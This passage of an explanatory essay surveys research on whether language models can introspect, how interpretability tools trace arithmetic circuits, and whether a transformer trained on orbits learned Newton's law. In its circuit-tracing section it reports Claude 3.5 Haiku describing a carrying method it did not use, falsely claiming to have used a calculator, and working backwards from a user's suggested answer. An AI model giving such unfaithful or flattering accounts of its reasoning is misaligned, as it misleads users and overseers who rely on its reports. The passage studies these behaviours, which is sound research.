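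| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were consistently better than substitutes from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. They acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which do not write out reasoning in this way, still had a small advantage.

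The substitutes, however, provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was apparently what any capable model would say about such a case. This was also an easier test for the self-explainers than the one in *Looking Inward*, because the outside models had not studied the behaviour of the model they were explaining. An outside model that had seen thousands of its diagnoses might have helped the predictors just as much as the self-explanations did.

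### The argument from shared architecture

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results like those of Li and colleagues follow from how the models are built. In their account, a model already works with its own internal numbers, while a different model has to learn what they mean, so the first model's advantage does not require any special ability to examine itself.

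Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Li and colleagues' results fit it well. The more an explainer's activations resembled those of Llama 3.1 8B, the better its descriptions generally were. The larger Llama needed a conversion between the smaller model's activations and its own. It scored 63.9 on single features when training started from a random conversion, and 74.1 when the researchers first fitted the conversion to make the two models' activations match.

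The most important result is that the predecessor, Llama 3 8B, described the features just as well, although it is a separate model and so counts as an outsider. The feature descriptions therefore do not meet the outside-observer standard for evidence of privileged access. The tests with internal changes and hints leave the question open, because Li and colleagues did not include a closely related model in them. The earlier study of grammar judgements did use near-identical models and found no sign of privileged access.

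Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models seemed to read their own activations. The models saw sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label that the experimenters had calculated from the model's activations, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the word vectors alone, before the model had processed them. These classifiers did at least as well as the models, so the task didn't require access to the activations. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common label.

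In another type of experiment, researchers add a pattern for some concept, such as "poetry", directly to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Someone who sees only the prompt cannot know about the change. Singh and colleagues also tested prompts that told the model to be obsessed with the concept. Some models that had detected the direct changes could not reliably distinguish them from these prompts, which suggests that they had noticed only that something was unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise found that models could detect an added concept without reliably identifying it.

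Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate, but the rule would be no more introspective than a thermostat. They want evidence that a model represents its own states *as* its own, and admit that they have no direct test for this.

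### Guessing the temperature

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), propose a stricter comparison with an outside observer. They say a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

They tested this with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model gives each possible next word a score *s*, and the temperature *T* turns the scores into probabilities:

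probability of a word = e^(s/T) / (sum of e^(s/T) over all possible words)

If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 73 per cent at a temperature of 2. Text produced at a high temperature therefore contains more surprising words.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Comsa and Shanahan, described a Gemini model that correctly estimated whether its temperature was high or low. They counted this as a "lightweight" form of introspection because the temperature helped cause the report. Song and colleagues objected that anyone could make the same estimate by reading the text. In their experiment, models did no better than chance at judging either their own temperature or that of other models. The models' guesses seemed to rely on what high-temperature text is generally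 like.

A model could in principle do better by comparing each word in its text with the probability it would have given that word. The models in this test apparently did not use that information. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might use it, and mention *Looking Inward* as evidence that training can produce privileged access.

### Replies to the objections

No study has yet answered the argument from architecture directly. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) comes closest. Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so fixed training explanations gradually go out of date. The paper reports that models' explanations nevertheless matched their new behaviour better than the old behaviour described in the training explanations. An observer trained only on those explanations would have no information about the change. However, a closely related model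 with the same training might change in the same way and describe the first model's new behaviour equally well.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that models trained to judge their own conduct did so substantially better than other models trained on the same data. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that training can make a model's reports depend on the internal signal they describe. It draws no conclusion about whether models have privileged access to their own workings, because it did not train a different model to make the same reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence "mixed".

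### Extraction without introspection

People who want to find out what a network is doing can use these tools without settling whether the describing model is examining itself or reading familiar numbers from a related model. They need correct descriptions that take little training data to produce. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores on four measures, compared with 24 to 66 per cent for Qwen. A developer who wants to describe a model's features should therefore train a copy or close relative of that model.

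The trained explainer's descriptions can even be better than the ones used to train it. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The public collection described it as technical terms about computation, but the trained explainer correctly described it as phrases that mark a contrast. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed only about 27 of the scores to errors by the explainer and more than 40 to poor original descriptions. They still recommend checking self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

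Activation oracles are harder to check because they can answer almost any question. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that they confidently made things up when asked for details. Most of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text the model was reading and comment on that, which is a simpler explanation for many apparent successes. For example, if asked whether a model is planning to deceive a customer, an oracle that recovers the words "refund" and "refuse" could give a plausible answer without detecting any plan. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to address such faults, but report only marginal improvements in the oracles' abilities.

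Oracles also give no indication of how confident they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tests ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, using models trained to hold a secret word that never appears in their output. When an investigator can list the possible words in advance, the best method is to have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, the investigator can ask the oracle for the word twenty times and see how often the answers agree. To turn that agreement into a reliable confidence estimate, the researchers needed only five secret words that they already knew.

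## How networks add numbers, and what they say they do

Arithmetic is a good way to test whether a model can accurately describe its own methods, because people know a rule for addition and researchers can check whether the model uses it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps.

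"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two calculations that a language model runs in parallel to add 36 and 59. One adds approximate sizes, so a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other adds only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Each result leaves several possible answers, but only 95 is close to 92 and ends in 5.

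The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how it had produced "95" in this longer conversation, they found the same two calculations as before and no carrying.

The model can therefore state a rule that fits its correct answers but plays no part in producing them. Quine's account does not include this combination.

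Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying, and a model that predicts such text well can produce the same explanation. Training also adjusted the weights until the model predicted correct sums, but no text described how to do this in a single step, so the model developed its own method. We can't tell from this one conversation how often models misdescribe their arithmetic.

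### How researchers trace a calculation

Examining a model's neurons one by one reveals little, because a single neuron usually has several unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, introduces a replacement model, which substitutes features for the neurons. The features are trained to reproduce the neurons' combined effect with only a few active at a time. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

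Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is active at regularly spaced points on this grid. A feature for sums near 92 is active along a diagonal band, because raising one number by one and lowering the other by one leaves the sum unchanged.

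A program then calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others and the final answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and influences as arrows. The researchers remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The remaining features form their proposed circuit, a set of connected features that together carry out a calculation.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the graph by changing feature activity in the original model. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contains features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

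They ran a similar test on addition. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in many texts that contain no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to work out the last digit.

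### When written reasoning matches the calculation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem to avoid the problem of explaining a calculation afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning first.

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | It worked out the square root of 64 as a step | It did calculate the square root of 64 |
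| The cosine of 23423 | It claimed to have used a calculator | It had no calculator, and they found no sign of a calculation |
| The same cosine, to be multiplied by 5, with a user's answer of 4 | It gave the cosine as 0.8 | It had divided 4 by 5 |

In the last example, the model worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In the square root problem, it always correctly calculated the square root of 64 as 8, whatever answer they suggested. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" in the cosine problem also moved the model away from 0.8.

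In the tests with planted hints, experimenters could tell that a hint had changed the answer, but not how. Tracing can reveal the steps between the hint and the answer. The evidence for the calculator example is weaker, because Lindsey and colleagues cannot rule out a calculation that their method missed. They also picked these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor looking for false reasoning in ordinary use would not have.

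### Addition on a circle

Researchers have come much closer to a complete account of a smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Their network added modulo 113, trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and learned to add the others correctly.

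The network places the numbers around a circle. Let P be the number at which the sums wrap around, and let k be a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and P. The angle between one number and the next is

w = 2πk / P

The number a is then at angle wa, and the network represents it by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). It represents b in the same way. Adding a and b means adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplying and adding the coordinates:

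cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the correct answer. The network therefore needs no separate step to subtract 113 from sums of 113 or more.

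We can work through 5 + 4 modulo 7 by hand. With k = 1, the angle w is about 51.4 degrees. The coordinates are roughly (−0.223, −0.975) for 5 and (−0.901, −0.434) for 4. The identities give

cos(9w) ≈ (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.22

sin(9w) ≈ (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.975

These are also the coordinates of the number 2. The table gives the score for each possible answer on this circle, on a second circle with k = 2, and on both together.

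| Possible answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One circle is enough to put 2 first, but the second circle increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra circles matter more when there are more numbers. Modulo 113, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores only about 0.0015 less than the right one. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores almost as well as the right one on one circle generally scores worse on others.

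### Testing the formula

Nanda and colleagues found this method by studying the network's weights and activity. To test their finding, they changed the network and measured the effect on its loss, an error score that is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability.

- Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores raised the loss significantly.
- Removing everything except the five circles lowered the loss by 70 per cent.
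- Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy.

In the second result, the simplified network did better than the original, which can happen when a simplification leaves out some of a network's errors, as Craven and Shavlik's decision trees did. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, so the description is nearly complete but not exact.

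Knowing the formula also let the researchers see when the network had learned it. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training pairs but failed on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually came to use the circles to answer the training pairs, but still did badly on new ones. The memorised answers faded only after that, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is known as "grokking". Someone who looked only at the network's answers would have thought it learned the rule suddenly, although most of the necessary circuit had formed before accuracy rose.

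### Another method that gives the same answers

A different network might learn modular addition in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar kinds of network to add modulo 59. Both arranged the numbers on circles. One kind added the angles, a method called the Clock. The other kind, in which the researchers had fixed the attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between words), used a method called the Pizza.

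The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 both lie on the line through the centre and 2. The midpoint of 6 and 10 is on the same line but on the other side of the centre, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and the network can identify the sum from the line without adding the angles.

This fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but these pairs have different sums. The formulas for the two methods reflect the difference:

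Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is zero when the two numbers being added lie opposite each other on a circle, so that circle alone cannot determine the answer. Several circles can make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right when they left it only one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they left it three.

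The two methods can be hard to tell apart. With a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75 per cent. A researcher who found circles, tried only the Clock formula and accepted a fairly good fit would have extracted the wrong rule. Some networks used more complicated methods than either, and others ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once.

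Later papers argue that the networks are more alike than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the different circuits as versions of one abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to arrange their output scores in the same geometric shape, even when their earlier layers differ. Whether two networks follow the same rule can therefore depend on how detailed the description is. "Represent the numbers on circles and score each possible sum" covers both methods, but it does not predict that Pizza networks will have trouble with opposite numbers.

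### Adding months

These small networks learned only modular addition, but a language model has to add in many contexts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) investigated how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models represent the months on a circle, so Llama might have answered by moving six steps round this circle from August to February, as the network of Nanda and colleagues moves round circles of 113 numbers.

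Instead, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism, in layer 18 of 32, for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Like the small networks, Llama represents each number on several circles, but with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the company Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, explains how the model adds 6 and 8 on each circle separately.

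| Period of the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

On the three smallest circles, 14 has the same positions as 4 and 24. The circle with period 20 separates it from these, and larger circles separate it from 34 and 54. The small circles help separate neighbouring numbers, which are close together on the large ones. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

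To check that the model uses the same mechanism for sums and months, the researchers copied part of its internal activity from one question to another. If the mechanism is shared, copying the activity from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should make the model answer February. At layer 18, copying produced the expected month about as often as the model answered ordinary questions about months correctly. The researchers also copied activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum. The model gave the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100 in more than 60 per cent of these tests, and it never gave the name of a month.

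The researchers also used this method to find the cause of some mistakes. The model often gets questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When the researchers copied the activity from questions like this into a sum, the model produced the right total (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63 per cent of the tests. So for many of these questions, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

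Much of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. Most of the additional errors involved two large numbers, so the researchers think they may have missed some neurons that handle the larger circles.

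### How strong the intervention has to be

Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the sum by moving its position on the circles. Four months after March is July, the seventh month, so changing the sum from 7 to 6 should make the model answer "June". Changes like this shifted the model's answers as expected, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size.

Goodfire's post claims that "the proof is in the steering", meaning that the success of these changes shows the model really calculates with the circles. But a footnote calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because the changes were so large. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the circles alone may not fully override the model's later calculations. A change of that size could also have effects that never occur in normal use. I find the copying experiments and the tests on the 28 neurons more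 convincing, because neither relied on exaggerating the circles.

The researchers have not worked out how the model turns 14 into February. They did not test questions that require subtraction, such as which month comes four months before July, and they warn that other models may work differently. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that further training sharpened Llama 3.1 8B's existing decimal circles, which suggests the model can improve at such tasks by refining a mechanism it already has.

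There is also more than one account of how language models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that they place numbers on a helix, a corkscrew shape, and add them with a version of the Clock method. The helix combines repeating patterns, such as one for the last digit, with a steady increase for the size of the number. Lindsey and colleagues instead describe features in Claude that work like entries in an addition table. Both accounts separate the last digit from the approximate size, so they may describe similar calculations at different levels of detail. But they concern different models, so it is hard to tell whether they conflict.

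### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their published examples are successes, and even in these they identified only a small part of what the model was doing. A reader who has seen only the examples of 36 + 59 and the capital of Texas will therefore overestimate how well the method works.

Some parts are missing because of how the method works. The replacement model never reproduces the original exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" to each graph to account for the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. In the cosine example, they could trace how the model got from the user's answer of 4 to a cosine of 0.8, but not why it attended to that answer. Someone investigating whether a model flatters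 its users would particularly want to know the reason.

Even a graph that looks complete may be wrong about the original model. The replacement model can reach the same result through a chain of steps that does not exist in the original. Tests that change features do not always reveal this, because the researchers' technique guarantees that some effects within the model will match the graph. The researchers therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final answers, which are not guaranteed to match.

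The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of work, while current models can write thousands of words of reasoning. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyze a network with one layer and one task. The 28 neurons in Llama are about six in every 100,000 of the model's neurons of that kind, and they explain only part of how it adds small numbers.

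In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs internally. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They list incompleteness and scalability among the open problems, and false confidence among the field's risks, since a partial or incorrect explanation may lead people to trust a model more than they should.

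### Whether the methods can scale

People who expect progress can point to how quickly the tools have developed. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024, only a few years after the early work on small networks. Anthropic released its tracing tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work in a report published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

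A network may also look more complicated than it is because researchers are using the wrong mathematics. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found that they seemed to need every possible frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was a result of analysing multiplication with tools designed for addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

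| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

When only remainders after division by 7 count, 5 is the same as 3⁵ and 4 is the same as 3⁴, so 5 and 4 can be multiplied by adding their exponents to get 9. The exponents wrap around after 6, so 9 becomes 3, and 3³ is 27, which leaves the same remainder as 20, namely 6. In the paper's analysis of the network in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the network's method turned out to be addition on a circle.

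Models' reuse of mechanisms might also reduce researchers' work. Llama uses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and sums, and Claude uses the same feature to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 in arithmetic and in journal references. If most mechanisms serve many tasks, researchers will need to find far fewer mechanisms than there are tasks. They would still need to learn how a model selects which mechanism to use. Lindsey and colleagues leave this open even for addition, where the model must detect that a journal reference calls for a sum before it can add.

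AI systems could do some of the manual work. Anthropic suggests they might help people understand the graphs, and Goodfire reports it is developing methods to find mechanisms like the addition module at scale. Trained explainers can already describe individual features, but researchers still have to check the descriptions. Barez and colleagues treat automation as one of six approaches in the field and propose safeguards for its use.

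But addition is an unusually favourable case for these methods. Mathematicians already understood the identities that Nanda and colleagues found in their network, and Goodfire acknowledges that its researchers would not have discovered Llama's addition module without earlier work on how models represent numbers. No comparable theory explains how to judge a business plan or choose the right tone for a letter, so researchers would not know in advance what kind of mechanism to look for.

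## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction with and without the law

The small network that added modulo 113 followed a formula that researchers recovered almost completely. An accurate network need not contain a compact formula, though, or it may contain a different one from the one researchers are looking for. Planetary motion is a good test because astronomers could predict it well before they could explain it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived such ellipses from his laws of motion and a law of gravitation:

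F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

### Predicting a position without a force

Kepler's method needs only the shape of the ellipse and the time. Let *a* be half the ellipse's long axis, *e* its eccentricity (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a very elongated orbit), *T* the time for one orbit and *t* the time since the planet was closest to the Sun. With the Sun at (0, 0), the position follows from a helper angle *E*, measured in radians:

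E − e sin E = 2πt / T

x = a(cos E − e)

y = a√(1 − e²) sin E

For a planet with *a* = 1 astronomical unit (AU, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun), *e* = 0.5 and a period *T* of one year, the right-hand side of the first equation is 1.571 after a quarter of a year. Trying a few values gives E ≈ 2.021, since 2.021 − 0.5 × 0.900 = 1.571. The planet is then at x = −0.435 − 0.5 = −0.935 and y = 0.866 × 0.900 = 0.78. An astronomer can estimate *a*, *e* and *T* from earlier positions, so the prediction continues a known curve without using force or mass.

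### Ten million simulated solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planets' positions. Each of its 10 million training sequences recorded the positions of one to ten planets in a different simulated solar system, at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide and represented by a symbol. The network predicted the next symbol much as a language model predicts the next word. It had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion symbols.

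The predictions for new solar systems had an R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, their average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another and generated the orbits by solving the equation for *E* above, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's rules and Newton's law give the same positions for such orbits, just as Quine's two grammars give the same English sentences. Accurate predictions therefore cannot show whether the network uses Kepler's rules, Newton's law or neither.

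### Learning a related task from a few examples

Vafa and colleagues looked instead at which rules the network favours when it learns something new. A small set of examples is compatible with many rules, so any learner has to favour some over others, a tendency called its *inductive bias*. A physicist who knows Newtonian mechanics would expect a new quantity to depend on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the system's state.

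The researchers invented 100 quantities, each a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each. If the network relied on the state, its copies should have made similar predictions for systems in similar states. They often failed to do so, and sometimes made similar predictions for systems in very different states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. To find out what law the network's predictions implied, they also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that would reproduce those predictions.

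### How a program searches for a formula

Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that reproduces given numbers. Ordinary curve fitting starts from a formula with a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression has to find the form as well. Vafa and colleagues used PySR, a free program that treats each formula as a tree. The tree for 16/(r × r), for example, has a division at the top, with 16 on one branch and a multiplication of two *r*'s on the other. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) and *SymTorch* (2026) describe the search, which works roughly as follows:

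1. The program creates several separate populations of formulas.
2. It picks a few formulas from a population at random and compares them on accuracy and simplicity. The best one usually wins.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy, for instance by turning a plus into a minus, adding or removing part of the tree, or swapping branches with another formula.
4. It simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants to fit the data better.
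5. It repeats these steps many times and keeps the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so the program also needs a way to decide when extra length is worthwhile. *Symbolic regression for precision LHC physics* (2024) explains one such score, which measures how fast the logarithm of the error falls as the formula grows:

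score = (log of previous error − log of new error) / (number of parts added)

Suppose the forces at distances of 1, 2 and 4 are 16.1, 3.9 and 1.0. The table gives the best constants and the mean squared error for four forms of increasing length. Complexity is the number of parts in the tree.

| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 1 | 42.8 | – |
| 13.9 / r | 3 | 6.76 | 0.92 |
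| 16.07 / (r × r) | 5 | 0.0049 | 3.61 |
| 16.15 / (r × r) − 0.07 | 7 | 0.0029 | 0.27 |

The last formula has the smallest error, but the inverse-square formula has by far the highest score. The extra constant in the last formula mostly fits the noise.

### Five wrong laws

Vafa and colleagues ran this search on five random samples of the network's force predictions, which they called galaxies. Each contained 1,000 points.

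| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state and averaged the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it was capable of finding the law.

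The control had the advantage of receiving the masses, while the transformer received only positions. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work it out from the orbit alone. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. Missing masses cannot explain the poor results in our own solar system, where the researchers had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. In a further experiment with two bodies of similar mass in each system, the search still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/eʳ.

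The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network switches between five laws. A symbolic regression program always returns its best candidate, even when no short formula fits well, and the best candidate may then depend on which points are in the sample. The variation among the formulas does suggest that no simple formula described the predictions.

Fine-tuning may also have damaged what the network had learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises this concern in its subtitle, *Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics*. Vafa and colleagues studied adaptation because people use such networks as a starting point for new tasks. A network that stores a law but does not use it when learning to predict forces would fail their test and be of little help with those tasks.

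Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested without fine-tuning. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the strength at the other 440. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the estimates were poor, although the models' training text contained plenty of physics. A model that can recite Newton's law may therefore fail to apply it to unlabelled data.

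### A network with Newton's physics built in

The same kind of search had succeeded three years earlier. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used NASA's records of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link, on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals, and kept the following three years for testing.

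The researchers had put a good deal of physics into the network before training:

- It received only the displacement between each pair of bodies, so their absolute location could not matter.
- Training rotated the whole system at random, which taught the network that no direction is special.
- One part of the network calculated an interaction for each pair, and the two bodies always received equal and opposite values. This is Newton's third law.
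- The network added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by a number learned for that body. The result was the body's acceleration, as in Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration.
- Distances and forces entered as logarithms, which made their enormous range easier to handle.

Training still had to determine the masses and how the interaction depends on them and on distance. Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 examples of the interactions the network had calculated, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The best-scoring of more than 100 million candidate formulas had the form of Newton's law of gravitation.

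The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers replaced the network's interaction part with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The masses were least accurate for bodies with little influence on others, such as Venus, which has no moon whose motion would reveal its pull.

The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose forecasts began to drift after several months. Like the simplified version of the modular-addition network, the formula left out some of the original network's errors.

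Vafa and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the physics in the graph network. Other explanations are possible, because the studies also differed in their data and in what they searched. Lemos and colleagues' data included moons, whose motion a single ellipse around the Sun could not describe because both the planet and the Sun pull on them. They also ran their search on a part of the network that they had designed to act as a force, whereas Vafa and colleagues first had to train their transformer to output forces.

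Symbolic regression can find the law of gravitation without a neural network, but it also needs some physics to start from. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) first finds Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from the Sun, and then gravitation. It calculates the forces beforehand from Newton's second law and does not search for deeper concepts, such as the nature of interactions.

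### From ellipses to forces

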